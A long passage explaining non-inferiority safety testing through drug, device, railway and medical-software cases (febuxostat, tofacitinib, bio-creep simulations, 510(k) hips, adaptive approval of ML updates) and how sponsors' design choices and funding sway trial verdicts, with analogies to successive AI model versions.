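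It is uncertain how much of the increase in deaths was real, because 56.6% of patients stopped their assigned drug and 45% did not complete all their visits. A later search found 199 more deaths among patients who had left the trial. Including them brought the totals to 332 deaths on febuxostat and 309 on allopurinol, and lowered the ratio to 1.09, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.28. The original excess may have been partly due to which patients happened to remain under observation. A real harm may also have faded once patients stopped the drug, and the university statement carried by Medical Xpress (2018) says that the raised risk of death did decrease in patients who stopped febuxostat.

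In 2019 the FDA added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, to febuxostat and limited the drug to patients for whom allopurinol had not worked or had caused severe side effects. European regulators had already asked for another trial, FAST, which enrolled 6,128 patients in the United Kingdom, Denmark and Sweden who were already taking allopurinol. The CARES result could have stopped FAST, but its safety committee reported confidentially to regulators, who let it continue, according to a University of Glasgow statement carried by Medical Xpress (2020).

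*Long term cardiovascular safety of febuxostat in comparison with allopurinol*, by Mackenzie, Ford and colleagues, reports 222 deaths on febuxostat and 263 on allopurinol in the FAST trial. Cardiovascular deaths were almost equal, at 117 and 122. FAST has the better data on who died because only about 6% of patients withdrew from all follow-up, and the investigators used national health records to find deaths and hospital admissions they might otherwise have missed.

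FAST does not fully refute the CARES result, because only a third of its patients had a history of cardiovascular disease, whereas all CARES patients did. Patients in FAST also stopped febuxostat about twice as often as allopurinol (32.4% compared with 16.5%), perhaps because they had all been taking allopurinol before the trial. This makes the on-treatment comparison harder to trust, though the analysis of all patients gave a similar hazard ratio of 0.89.

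Combining the two trials' ratios for cardiovascular death, weighted by their precision, gives about 1.13, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.35. If the true ratios were the same, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large between the trials about 7% of the time. Together, the trials are much more reassuring than CARES alone, but they don't rule out a 30% increase in cardiovascular deaths.

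### Tofacitinib: a failed test

The FDA required the maker of tofacitinib, a rheumatoid arthritis drug, to compare it with TNF inhibitors, an older group of arthritis drugs, in patients aged 50 or over with at least one additional cardiovascular risk factor. Ytterberg, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) describe this trial, ORAL Surveillance, in *Cardiovascular and Cancer Risk with Tofacitinib in Rheumatoid Arthritis*. Its two main outcomes were major cardiovascular events and cancers, each with a limit of 1.8.

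Over a median of four years, 98 of 2,911 patients on tofacitinib (3.4%) had a major cardiovascular event, compared with 37 of 1,451 on a TNF inhibitor (2.5%). The upper confidence limit for the hazard ratio was 1.94, above the non-inferiority margin of 1.8, so the trial did not show non-inferiority. The trial also did not show non-inferiority for cancer, which affected 4.2% of patients on tofacitinib and 2.9% of those on a TNF inhibitor. The hazard ratio for cancer was 1.48, with a confidence interval from 1.04 to 2.09.

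The cardiovascular interval includes 1, so tofacitinib would have passed on this outcome under the no-detected-harm rule. The trial's size does not easily explain its failure on the non-inferiority test. With 135 events divided between the groups as they were, a drug exactly as safe as the TNF inhibitors would have had about an 86% chance of passing. The limit was also generous. Under the 1.3 limit used for diabetes drugs, tofacitinib would have passed with this many events only if the observed ratio had been below about 0.9.

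Failing the test did not prove that tofacitinib raised cardiovascular risk by 80%, or at all. The FDA had other evidence to consider in deciding what to do. Cancers had increased significantly, and in 2019 an interim review had found more blood clots in the lungs and more deaths among patients on the higher dose. The investigators moved those patients to the lower dose but kept them in their original group for the analysis, which probably made the higher dose look safer than it was.

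In September 2021 the FDA required tofacitinib to carry boxed warnings about heart attacks, strokes, cancer, blood clots and death, and limited it to patients for whom a TNF inhibitor had not worked or had caused intolerable side effects. It applied the same measures to baricitinib and upadacitinib, two other Janus kinase inhibitors that the trial had not tested. The FDA reasoned that drugs with a similar mechanism might carry similar risks, and the makers of these two had no comparable trial to show otherwise. This put the burden of proof on those makers, as a presumption of harm would.

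## Choosing the comparator, and decline over successive versions

Companies tested the new diabetes drugs against a placebo, whereas the maker of tofacitinib had to test it against an older group of arthritis drugs. Either kind of trial can support a claim of "no less safe", but the meaning of that claim depends on the comparator.

### The previous version, the best one or a fixed standard

A developer that releases a series of versions can compare each new one with the previous version, the best version so far, or a fixed standard such as the first version. The table applies these three rules to five versions, assuming a margin of 2 percentage points and studies large enough to measure each difference exactly.

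| Version | True failure rate | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the first version | Compared with the best version so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | – | – | – |
| 2 | 2.5% | −1.5, passes | −1.5, passes | −1.5, passes |
| 3 | 3.5% | +1.0, passes | −0.5, passes | +1.0, passes |
| 4 | 5.0% | +1.5, passes | +1.0, passes | +2.5, fails |
| 5 | 6.5% | +1.5, passes | +2.5, fails | +4.0, fails |

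Every version passes against its predecessor, although version 5 fails more than two and a half times as often as version 2.

According to the EMA draft, the comparator of most interest for a claim of non-inferior risk is usually the best available treatment on current evidence. This stops a sponsor from making its drug look good by choosing a poor comparator. But the best treatment overall is not always the safest. A cancer drug may be the standard because it saves the most lives, despite severe side effects. A new drug that is no less safe than that standard could still be more dangerous than several other treatments.

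The comparator also needs a good record. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* warns that comparing two new therapies, with little evidence behind either, typically teaches investigators little. Fleming gives the example of a trial that compares a new antibiotic with vancomycin. If many of the patients carry bacteria that resist vancomycin, the new drug may look just as effective when neither drug works. Similarly, a new AI model may be no less safe than a previous version whose failure rate nobody has measured properly.

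A developer could set a maximum failure rate, such as 5%, instead of using a comparator. This limit does not change from one version to the next, but a worse version can pass if later studies use easier cases. Testing the old and new versions on the same cases avoids this problem, which is a good reason to keep an old version available.

### How small losses add up

Bio-creep is a gradual decline over successive versions, each of which was accepted as non-inferior to the one before. In the worst case, each version is worse than the last by the full margin. With a margin of 2 percentage points, five such versions raise a harm rate from 4% to 14%. Relative margins compound, so three successive hazard ratios of 1.3 multiply to about 2.2. The diabetes trials avoided this because they compared each drug with a placebo rather than with the last drug to pass.

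The worst case is very unlikely in practice. A system that is worse by exactly Δ passes only 2.5% of the time, so the chance of five such systems passing in a row is about one in 100 million. Smaller losses are much more likely to get through. With 2,000 trials of each system, which is the right number for a margin of 2 points, the new system passes if the observed difference is below about 0.72 points. If the old system fails 4% of the time and the new one 5%, the chance of passing is

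Φ((0.72 − 1)/0.66) ≈ 33%

If the developer proposed ten versions in a row, each 1 point worse than the version then in use, the failure rate would rise from 4% to nearly 7% on average. None of the approvals would be a Type I error, because each approved version would be within the margin of the one it replaced.

Larger studies make this kind of creep more likely. With 20,000 trials of each system, the version that is 1 point worse would pass over 99% of the time. The test is working as intended, since the developer decided in advance that an increase of 1 point was tolerable. But the developer did not decide how many such increases to tolerate.

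Whether quality declines depends on which versions the developer proposes. A version that is 1 point safer almost always passes. If every proposed version is either 1 point safer or 1 point less safe, then with 2,000 trials of each system the average failure rate rises only if more than about three-quarters of the proposals are less safe. With 20,000 trials, it rises if more than half are. Most developers are trying to improve their products, so their proposals may be good enough to prevent a decline. But a developer that is mainly cutting costs or adding features may unintentionally make most versions slightly less safe.

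If careless testing gives 10% of each group the wrong system, the chance of passing the version that is 1 point worse rises from 33% to about 45%. Mo and colleagues point out that a worse treatment approved in this way can become the comparator in the next trial, which lowers the standard again.

### Simulations of successive drug trials

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated long series of drug trials to estimate how often bio-creep would occur. Each series started with a placebo-controlled trial of an effective drug, followed by ten non-inferiority trials of new drugs. A new drug had to preserve at least half of the comparator's effect, and could then become the comparator for the next trial. The simulations varied how good the new drugs were and how many events each trial recorded, with 1,000 series for each combination.

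A drug counted as ineffective if the event rate on placebo was no more than 1.1 times the rate on the drug, and as harmful if it was worse than placebo. The table gives the highest rates found under three conditions.

| Effect of a given drug from trial to trial | Series that approved an ineffective drug | Series that approved a harmful drug |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | up to 6.0% | up to 1.0% |
| Varies at random | up to 13.3% | up to 3.1% |
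| Declines steadily | up to 16.3% | up to 4.9% |

When the constancy assumption held, bio-creep was rare. The 6% figure came from small trials of drugs that were on average much weaker than the first drug, and it fell to 1% in trials with 500 events. In the bottom row, the share of patients who could respond to this type of drug fell from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last. Larger trials helped less there. Even in trials with 500 events, an ineffective drug was still approved in up to 10.2% of series.

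The ineffective drugs usually appeared late in a series, after many approvals, and tended to follow a first trial that had greatly overestimated the original drug's benefit. When Everson-Stewart and Emerson used an analysis that ignored the uncertainty about the comparator's effect, an ineffective drug was approved in up to 48% of series and a harmful one in up to 36%.

Their result most relevant to software gets less attention in the paper. In most of the simulations, new drugs always came from the same pool, so a bad approval did not make the next candidate worse. But a new version of a program is normally a modification of the current one. When the simulated new drugs were on average slightly weaker than the standard drug at the time, and varied little, 23.3% of series approved an ineffective drug and 12.7% a harmful one, even with the correct analysis. With a fixed pool of otherwise similar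 drugs, no series approved either kind. The constancy assumption also failed in these simulations, so they do not show how much effect the changing pool would have if constancy held.

Odem-Davis and Fleming (2015), in *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials*, found that the risk of approving inadequate drugs could be great even when the comparator's effect stayed constant. Their conclusion is more worrying than Everson-Stewart and Emerson's, largely because the two studies define failure differently. Everson-Stewart and Emerson counted drugs that did almost nothing, whereas Odem-Davis and Fleming counted drugs that lost too much of the standard treatment's effect.

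*Designs with Active Controls* (Fleming, 2024), for example, presents historical pneumonia data in which 49.4% of untreated patients died within 21 days, compared with 16.1% of those on antibiotics. A new antibiotic with a death rate of 37% would be clearly better than nothing, so it would not count as ineffective in the first study. But it would lose more than 60% of the benefit that patients now get. Claims about harm are closer to the second definition, because users care about how much safety they have lost, even if the product is still safer than a much worse alternative.

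The studies also disagree about how much the choice of comparator matters. Everson-Stewart and Emerson tried two comparators, the approved drug with the best estimated effect and the drug against which an ineffective one would most easily pass. The results were almost the same, because a sponsor does not know which drugs are truly weak and cannot easily tell a drug with an overestimated effect from a good one. Odem-Davis and Fleming found that the risk did depend on how the comparator was chosen, as well as on the width of the margin and any bias in the estimate of the comparator's effect. They recommend using the best available treatment. A software developer knows more about its old versions than a drug company knows about its rivals' drugs, so it could more easily pick a weak comparator.

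### Medical devices and substantial equivalence

Some regulations rely on comparison with predecessors but do not require a non-inferiority test. In the United States, most moderate-risk medical devices reach the market through a route called 510(k). The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It may have different technology if this raises no different questions of safety and the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

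The predicate may itself have reached the market through 510(k), so a chain of comparisons can lead back to devices sold before 1976, when the law began to require this kind of review. Most applications include no clinical trial. The manufacturer instead compares designs, materials and laboratory results, usually without stating how large an increase in patient harm the evidence rules out.

DePuy's ASR XL hip implant, in which a metal ball moves against a metal cup, came to market this way. Its chain of predicates included early metal-on-metal designs that surgeons had abandoned, and the FDA cleared it without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in August 2010, after data from the joint registry for England and Wales showed that about 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed a repeat operation within five years. In 2016 the FDA began requiring makers of metal-on-metal total hips to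 provide direct evidence of safety and effectiveness.

The case shows that each device in a long chain can resemble its predecessor in the features that the manufacturer compares while nobody measures the harm to patients. It is not a clear example of bio-creep, because there was no series of trials in which each hip turned out slightly worse than the last. If about 3% of conventional hips need a repeat operation within five years, a trial with 200 patients in each group would have had about a 96% chance of detecting an increase to 13%. But the trial would have delayed the device by more than five years, and requiring such a trial before every small modification would hold back many improvements.

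Heart devices often do go through non-inferiority trials, and bio-creep is a more direct concern there. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials, found many trials comparing stents or heart valves from different manufacturers in which the new device had no clear advantage. These trials often allowed relative margins above 1.5. Two successive 50% increases in risk would raise it to 2.25 times the original level, so wide margins are especially risky when manufacturers test each generation only against the last. The review also describes stents that the body gradually absorbs, whose expected advantages over ordinary stents may not have existed. This supports the EMA's rule against using assumed advantages to justify a wider margin.

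### The railway principle

Railway engineers have a stricter principle: a new transport system must offer an overall level of risk at least as good as that of any equivalent existing system. The European railway standard EN 50126 describes this principle, called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good"), as one way to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

Requiring a new system to be no less safe "overall" allows trade-offs. A driverless metro line might have more accidents at the platform doors, as long as it has enough fewer collisions that the total risk is no higher. This gives engineers useful freedom, but it can move risk from one group to another, for example from passengers to track workers.

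GAMAB has a margin of zero, so if engineers always knew the true risks, no series of new systems could get gradually worse. In practice they have to estimate the risks, and serious accidents are too rare to be counted in a trial. GAMAB does not set a required level of certainty for the estimate. If the developer in the earlier example accepted any new version whose observed failure rate was no higher than the old one's, a version that was 1 point worse would pass about 6% of the time with 2,000 trials of each system. This is much better than 33%, but an equally safe version would pass only half the time.

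The required level of safety also depends on which existing system engineers must match. If it is the best equivalent system, that level can only rise. If they may choose any convenient one, an old and relatively dangerous line could justify a new one that is no better. A novel system may have no equivalent. EN 50126 also describes a German principle that avoids comparison with other systems. Under this principle, a single technical system may add no more than about one in 100,000 to a person's annual risk of death.

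### Approving updates to medical software

Repeated comparison is a more pressing problem for software, because a company can propose updates every month. In 2019 the FDA suggested that makers of medical machine-learning software could agree on a procedure with the agency in advance and release updates that satisfied it without separate review. The FDA did not specify a procedure. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) tested several candidates in simulations.

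Feng and colleagues judged the simulated diagnostic software by its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it correctly identified, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly cleared. An update was acceptable if it was better on one measure and no more than 5 percentage points worse on the other. A company can exploit this rule. In one simulation, each proposed update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the company alternated which measure got worse. After two such updates, the software was 1.25 points worse on both.

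The table shows the sensitivity of the approved software under five policies. The first two columns of results give the final value, and the last gives the average over the whole simulation. Specificity followed almost the same pattern.

| Policy | Updates gradually get worse | Updates improve, then alternately decline and improve | Every update is a large improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
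| Approve every update | – | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Test against the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Test against the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Test against all approved versions, with an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |

Testing against only the last approved version allowed quality to fall by about 7 points when updates were getting worse. Testing against only the first version prevented that, but failed in the second simulation, where the software had improved so much that an update could lose most of the gains and still be better than the first version. Testing against all approved versions avoided both problems, because an update had to be acceptable compared with even the best of them.

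This last policy also keeps the expected number of bad approvals at or below 0.2 in any window of 15 time periods. An approval is bad if the update is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier. Each proposed update uses part of this error allowance, and the company can reuse that part once the update is far enough in the past. The policy compares an update with the oldest approved version first and stops at the first failure, so it can use the same error rate for every comparison without correcting for multiple comparisons.

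Under a variant of the policy, a company earns extra budget by showing that an update is better than the previous benchmark. Feng and colleagues based the reward on proven improvements rather than the number of approvals because a company could otherwise earn more budget by alternating between two similar versions. The variant performed about as well in these simulations.

The main drawback of the error budget is that it delays good updates. When every update was a large improvement, the policy with the budget had an average sensitivity of 75.3%, compared with 79.0% for approving everything. The protection is also temporary, because the budget renews and bad approvals can accumulate over many windows. A permanent budget would run out, and the company could then make no more updates. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could carry out a full review every couple of years, with the automatic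 policy handling updates in between.

### When the data keep changing

The error budget works only if the versions keep roughly the same ranking over time. Feng and colleagues also simulated updates that were worse on average but looked better at certain times. The policy approved some of these at the wrong moment, and the software ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the version that never changed. Real patients, treatments and medical records change, so this is a serious limitation.

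Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, tried to solve the problem by letting the approval policy itself adapt. The method starts with several approval strategies, from cautious to permissive, and gives each an equal weight. After each batch of new data, it updates the weights:

new weight ∝ old weight × e^(−λ × loss)

The loss measures how badly the software approved by that strategy performed, and λ sets how quickly the weights change. Strategies that approve poor updates soon lose influence. The software may also make no prediction, for a fixed penalty. In a hospital, this might mean leaving a case to the doctor.

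With that option, a developer can set λ to guarantee that the average loss stays below the loss from abstaining plus a chosen margin, even if the company proposes bad updates, as long as conditions do not change too abruptly. In four simulations, the method's 12-strategy version did at least as well as the best of four fixed strategies.

Feng also tested the method on models that predicted deaths from the records of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. For a model that was never updated, the loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over ten years. Approving every retrained model gave the lowest average loss, 0.075, so refusing updates was riskier here than approving them all without checks. The adaptive method came close to the lowest loss, at about 0.08. On a dataset of Yelp reviews, it did almost as well as repeated testing, which was the best strategy there.

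The guarantee applies to the average over time, so a bad version could still do harm for a while before the weights adjusted. It is also useful only where abstaining is safe, as when a diagnostic program refers a case to a doctor. A car in moving traffic cannot safely stop making decisions.

### Comparing the remedies

Repeated comparison creates two separate problems. Small losses within the margin can add up, and each new test is another chance to approve a system that is worse by more than the margin. An error budget deals only with the second problem. If ten proposed versions are each worse than the comparator by exactly 2 points, the chance that at least one passes is

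1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22%

A developer can reduce this to 2.5% by using an error rate of 0.25% for each test. The table compares this approach with the remedies for the first problem. The sample sizes give an equally safe version a 90% chance of passing when the comparator fails 4% of the time.

| Rule for each of ten updates | Trials of each system per update | Largest total increase if every approval is correct | Chance of at least one wrong approval, if all ten versions are at the margin |
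|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version, 2-point margin | 2,000 | 20 points | 22% |
| Previous version, 0.2-point margin | 200,000 | 2 points | 22% |
| First version, 2-point margin | 2,000 | 2 points | 22% |
| First version, 2-point margin, 0.25% error rate | 3,200 | 2 points | 2.5% |

The second row shows a total allowance for decline, divided equally between the ten updates. It gives the same protection against accumulated losses as a comparison with the first version, but needs a hundred times as many trials. The much smaller number needed for the comparison with the first version supports Fleming's view that avoiding bio-creep does not necessarily require huge trials. Adding an error budget increases the number of trials by only about 60%.

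A total allowance is more useful when the first version no longer exists. The developer can add up the estimated increases so far and stop when they reach the limit. But the total becomes less certain with each update. If the developer runs 2,000 new trials of each system for every update, the total after ten updates has a margin of error of almost 4 points either way, compared with 1.2 points for a direct comparison with the first version. It is therefore worth some expense to keep the first version working. The developer should also run it again in each study, because reusing a single old measurement that happened to be too high would make every later version look safer by comparison than it is.

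Drug researchers have proposed similar remedies. *A victim of its own progress*, on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on the comparator's original placebo-controlled trials, not just on its results against another drug. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* describes a way to find the shortest effective course of treatment by testing many lengths in a single trial, so that no shortened course becomes the comparator for an even shorter one. A developer with several candidate versions could likewise test them all together against the same reference.

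A fixed reference becomes too lenient as the product improves, as Feng and colleagues showed in their second simulation. To avoid this, the developer can replace the reference only when a new version has proved safer in a superiority test. The reference then never gets worse, apart from occasional errors, and later versions cannot lose more than one margin's worth of the proven gains. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a related idea, the "safe reference model".

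Requiring a new version to pass tests against several references gives more protection but delays more good updates. An equally safe version with a 90% chance of passing each of three tests might have only a 70% chance of passing them all. A reference may also become irrelevant if people start using the product for different tasks. The developer then has to choose new test cases, run the old reference on them, and decide whether the original margin still makes sense.

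## How sponsors' choices affect the result

The sponsor of a study is the party that pays for it and gains from a favourable result. In medicine this is usually the company that makes the new product. The sponsor often chooses the null hypothesis, the margin, the error rate, the comparator, the outcome and the set of results to analyse, and decides what to publish. It can make all of these choices in its own favour without falsifying any data.

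### One data set, several verdicts

In the developer's study of 1,000 trials of each system, the old system failed 40 times and the new one 46 times, and the upper limit for the difference in failure rates was 2.4 percentage points. At the same 2.5% error rate, the new system fails the test if Δ is 2 points but passes if Δ is 2.5. Each row of the table shows another single change to the plan that would turn the failed test into a pass.

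| What the developer changes | Upper limit, in points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Δ = 2, error rate 2.5%) | 2.4 | fails |
| Margin: 2.5 points instead of 2 | 2.4 | passes |
| Error rate: 10% instead of 2.5% | 1.8 | passes |
| Null hypothesis: the no-detected-harm rule | – | passes |
| Comparator: an older version that failed 50 times in 1,000 | 1.5 | passes |
| Outcome: only failures that did lasting damage (20 for the old system, 23 for the new one) | 1.6 | passes |
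| Analysis population: leaves out four of the new system's failed trials as invalid | 1.96 | passes |

Some of these changes could be reasonable. A power cut can make a trial invalid, and users may care only about lasting damage. But excluding just four of 2,000 trials changes the verdict, and a developer can probably find reasons to discard four failures if it looks hard enough.

The wider margin leaves the error rate at 2.5%, but that is now the chance of passing a system that is worse by 2.5 points. A system that is worse by 2 points would pass about 7% of the time. Ibuprofen passed in the PRECISION trial because of a change of this kind.

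The developer can also improve its chances by choosing what to report. If it runs the study twice and publishes only a success, the chance of a published success rises from 63% to about 86% for an equally safe system, and from 19% to 34% for one that is worse by 1 point. Measuring several outcomes has a similar effect. A system that is worse by the full margin on five unrelated kinds of harm will pass on at least one of them about 12% of the time.

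### How often sponsors succeed

The best-known figure on sponsors' success comes from *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* (Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues, 2015), which found favourable results in 55 of 57 company-funded trials with a non-inferiority or equivalence design. A result counted as favourable if the new treatment succeeded on at least one main outcome. The researchers took a random half of the randomised trials that PubMed listed for 2011 and kept those that compared two or more active treatments in at least 100 patients. Companies had funded 182 of the 319 trials that remained.

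The odds of a favourable result were 2.8 times as high in trials with company funding and 3.2 times as high in trials with a non-inferiority or equivalence design, after adjusting each figure for the other factor and for sample size. Companies also chose these designs more often, in 31% of their trials compared with 21% of other trials.

Replying to Flacco and colleagues in the letter *Noninferiority is (too) common in noninferiority trials*, Soonawala, Dekkers and colleagues (2016) pointed out that 20 of the 28 trials without company funding had also succeeded. They also re-examined 175 comparisons they had collected earlier from trials published between 1993 and 2009. The new treatment succeeded in 145 of these (83%), with no important difference between funders. They concluded that the design is very "safe" for anyone who wants a favourable result, whether or not a company funds the trial.

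In *Assessing the Justification, Funding, Success, and Survival Outcomes of Randomized Noninferiority Trials* (2019), Gyawali, Tessema and colleagues examined 23 trials of cancer drugs in which the main outcome was how long patients lived. They found no link between a trial's funding and its success.

| Survey | Company-funded trials that succeeded | Other trials that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Flacco and colleagues | 55 of 57 (96%) | 20 of 28 (71%) |
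| Soonawala and colleagues | about 83% | about 83% |
| Gyawali and colleagues | 10 of 12 (83%) | 8 of 11 (73%) |

The gap in the first row is too large to attribute to chance, which would produce one that large less than 1% of the time. The finding of "no association" in the cancer trials does not contradict it. There were only 23 of those trials, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference between funders runs from about −23 to +44 percentage points, which includes the gap Flacco and colleagues found. The larger set of 175 comparisons is better evidence that the gap is not universal.

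In the cancer trials, the reason for using the design did differ by funder. Gyawali and colleagues considered a non-inferiority trial justified if the new treatment was cheaper, easier to take, needed less often or better for patients' quality of life. Nine trials met none of these criteria. Companies funded eight, and the ninth had mixed funding. One of the eight compared lenvatinib with sorafenib for liver cancer. Lenvatinib cost more and had no other benefit that the reviewers could identify, yet the trial's margin, a hazard ratio of 1.08, was the strictest in the group. A sponsor can evidently set a strict margin even when there is little reason to run a non-inferiority trial.

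Four of the 23 trials used looser confidence intervals than the usual 95%, three of them at 90% and one at 80%. None of the four was funded only by companies; three had public funding and one had mixed funding. All four would have reached the same verdict with a 95% interval.

Comparing company-funded trials with the rest can hide a sponsor's influence, because the sponsor may be the maker of the old drug. Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007), in *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, examined 192 trials comparing a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, with another drug. Overall, company-funded trials were not clearly more likely to favour the drug being tested. But among the 95 company-funded trials, the odds of a favourable result were about 20 times as high when the maker of the test drug provided the money. The confidence interval is very wide,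 from about 4 to 93, but even its lower end is a large effect. Most of these trials were not non-inferiority trials, so the finding is about sponsors rather than the design.

Trials in which rival companies share the cost might balance these interests, but they are rare. Flacco and colleagues found only three in which two companies paid to compare their products with each other's. *Industry sponsorship and selection of comparators in randomized clinical trials* (2010) covered 577 trials that 15 large companies registered in 2006. Two or more companies sponsored a comparison of different companies' treatments in only 18 of them.

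### Weighing the explanations

A high success rate alone is not a sign of bias. Suppose that all 57 company drugs in the 2011 sample were exactly as good as their comparators, and that every trial had 90% power. We would then expect about 51 trials to succeed, and the chance of 55 or more successes would be about 7%. With 80% power, the chance of that many would be far below 1%. The companies therefore did somewhat better than expected from equal drugs and ordinary power, though the generous definition of "favourable" accounts for some of this.

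Selective publication could account for the rest. In *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov*, Reinaud, Mavoungou and colleagues (2025) found no publications for a fifth of 266 non-inferiority trials completed between 2010 and 2015. If companies had left the same share of their trials out of the 2011 literature, and every missing trial had failed, the real success rate would have been 55 out of about 72, or 77%. That is a worst case, since some trials go unpublished for reasons other than failure.

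Direct evidence of missing trials is mixed. Aberegg and colleagues plotted the results of 151 comparisons against trial size and found few small trials that strongly favoured the old treatment, the pattern that selective publication would leave. Two formal tests for this pattern were not significant, but such tests are known to be insensitive. A similar plot in *Efficacy of experimental treatments compared with standard treatments in non-inferiority trials* (Soonawala, Middelburg and colleagues, 2010) was symmetrical, with no such shortage of small trials.

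That earlier study, the source of the 175 comparisons in the letter, tested a more serious charge, that companies use non-inferiority trials to get worse treatments accepted. If this were common, the new treatments should do worse on average when the results are pooled, but they did not. The pooled risk ratio was 0.994 (confidence interval 0.978 to 1.010), where a ratio above 1 would favour the old treatment. The ratio was 0.978 for company-funded trials and 1.008 for publicly funded ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

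The study also found no evidence that companies choose wider margins. The median margin, expressed as a risk ratio, was 1.30 in company-funded trials and 1.31 in publicly funded ones. Both are wide, allowing about 30% more bad outcomes.

The pooled ratio is reassuring about the treatments only if the trials measured the right thing. A sponsor that picks a weak comparator, gives it at a poor dose or measures an insensitive outcome changes the ratio in each trial, so pooling many such trials would still give a figure near 1. Bero and colleagues found some evidence that the quality of measurement matters, since statin trials with adequate blinding were less likely to favour the test drug. Soonawala and colleagues found that the old treatments performed slightly better on average than the investigators had expected. This suggests that the comparators were not generally given badly, but it doesn't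 show whether better ones were available.

The more innocent explanation is that companies mostly test drugs they already have reason to think are similar to the old ones. Large trials are expensive and usually follow smaller ones that would have revealed a much worse drug. Many new drugs are also close chemical relatives of old ones. This probably explains much of the high success rate and the pooled ratio near 1. Flacco and colleagues list it alongside more rigorous trials, favourable design and selective publication, and say that nobody can currently determine how much each contributes.

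If sponsors do mostly test similar drugs, few bad products reach a non-inferiority test, so the surveys are weak evidence of how well the test would stop one. The surveys also mostly concern benefits. A company usually has less early information about rare harms than about whether its drug works, so it cannot screen out dangerous products as easily as ineffective ones.

### Unregistered margins and changed objectives

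Medical journals have required investigators to register trials publicly since 2005, partly to stop them from changing the outcome after seeing the data. But the registration may not include the margin. Of the 266 older trials that Reinaud and colleagues examined on ClinicalTrials.gov, only 8 (3.0%) had the margin in their first registration. For another 20, investigators added it after collecting the last data on the main outcome. Of 327 trials registered in 2022 and 2023, 30 (9.2%) had the margin in their first registration.

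Nearly all the published papers state a margin (196 of 208), but readers usually cannot use the registry to check when the investigators chose it. Trials also rarely registered other choices in the table above. About 4% of trials in each group registered an error rate, and 5% of the older trials and 3% of the recent ones registered which patients the main analysis would include. Universities and hospitals funded most of the recent trials, so companies are not the only sponsors that leave these choices unregistered.

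This evidence does not prove that investigators often change the margin. In the five trials that gave a margin both at registration and in the paper, it was the same, but investigators who register a margin are probably the least likely to change it. An earlier study that compared protocols sent to ethics committees with the resulting papers found different margins in 9% of cases. The choice of which patients to include in the main analysis seems to change more often. Of 103 trials that named their main analysis population when they posted results on the registry, only 66 used the same one in the paper.

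A sponsor can also change the objective after seeing the results. Suppose the developer had hoped to show that its new system was *safer*, but with 46 failures against 40, the superiority test fails. The developer might then announce that the system is non-inferior, with a margin of 2.5 points. If it can choose the margin at this stage, it can always succeed by picking one just above the upper limit of the confidence interval.

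Switching from non-inferiority to superiority is less of a problem than the reverse, because superiority uses a margin of zero, which nobody can adjust to fit the data. In its 2000 advice on switching, the EMA accepts non-inferiority as a fallback for a failed superiority trial if the sponsor defined the margin beforehand. It warns that justifying a margin afterwards is likely to be difficult, except in the rare cases where a widely accepted value already exists.

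Investigators may often be tempted to claim non-inferiority from a trial that was not designed to test it. Rajendrabose and colleagues (2025) estimate that 12.9% of negative trials comparing two active treatments could have had a non-inferiority design. The conclusions of these trials often contained spin, presenting the results as more favourable than they were. Investigators can still report the confidence interval without claiming to have passed a non-inferiority test they had not planned.

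One trial that Aberegg and colleagues reviewed tested whether an older type of heart stent, coated with paclitaxel, was non-inferior to one coated with everolimus. The paclitaxel stent had 2.7 percentage points more bad outcomes, with an interval from about 1 to 5. It failed the test because the interval extended past the margin of 4. The investigators then took the unusual step of reversing the hypothesis and declaring the everolimus stent superior. The data supported that claim. But the investigators had written in their introduction that paclitaxel stents were inferior for most patients, so it is hard to see why they asked patients to accept one.

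### The ethical dispute

Garattini and Bertele' (2007) called for an end to all non-inferiority trials in *Non-inferiority trials are unethical because they disregard patients' interests*. Garattini later drafted an opinion for Italy's National Bioethics Committee, *Bioethical Problems in Clinical Experimentation with Noninferiority Plan* (2009), which sets out the argument at length.

Critics mainly object that patients who join a non-inferiority trial risk getting something worse than the treatment they would otherwise have had, even though the investigators do not expect the new treatment to work better. In a superiority trial, the investigators at least hope that it will. The critics add that few patients would agree to take part if someone explained this to them clearly.

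They also reject the usual justifications, on the grounds that each one calls for a superiority trial:

- If the new drug is for patients who do not respond to the old one, the company should test it on those patients and show that it works better for them.
- If a weekly dose helps people keep to their treatment, their health should improve, and the trial should show that.
- If the new drug is safer, the company should test whether it is safer.

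Critics say companies avoid superiority trials because a failed one can damage a product's image, while a non-inferiority trial is cheaper and less likely to fail.

The Committee's main example is the COMPASS trial, which compared two drugs for dissolving clots after a heart attack, saruplase and streptokinase. Its margin would have allowed 50% more deaths, or 35 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients on top of an expected 70. The trial needed about 3,000 patients, whereas three superiority trials of similar drugs had enrolled more than 90,000. The margin is as hard to defend as the Committee says, but the trial's confidence interval was still useful. In Soonawala and colleagues' data, the risk ratio was 0.85 with an upper limit of 1.12, which ruled out an increase of more than about 8 deaths per 1,000.

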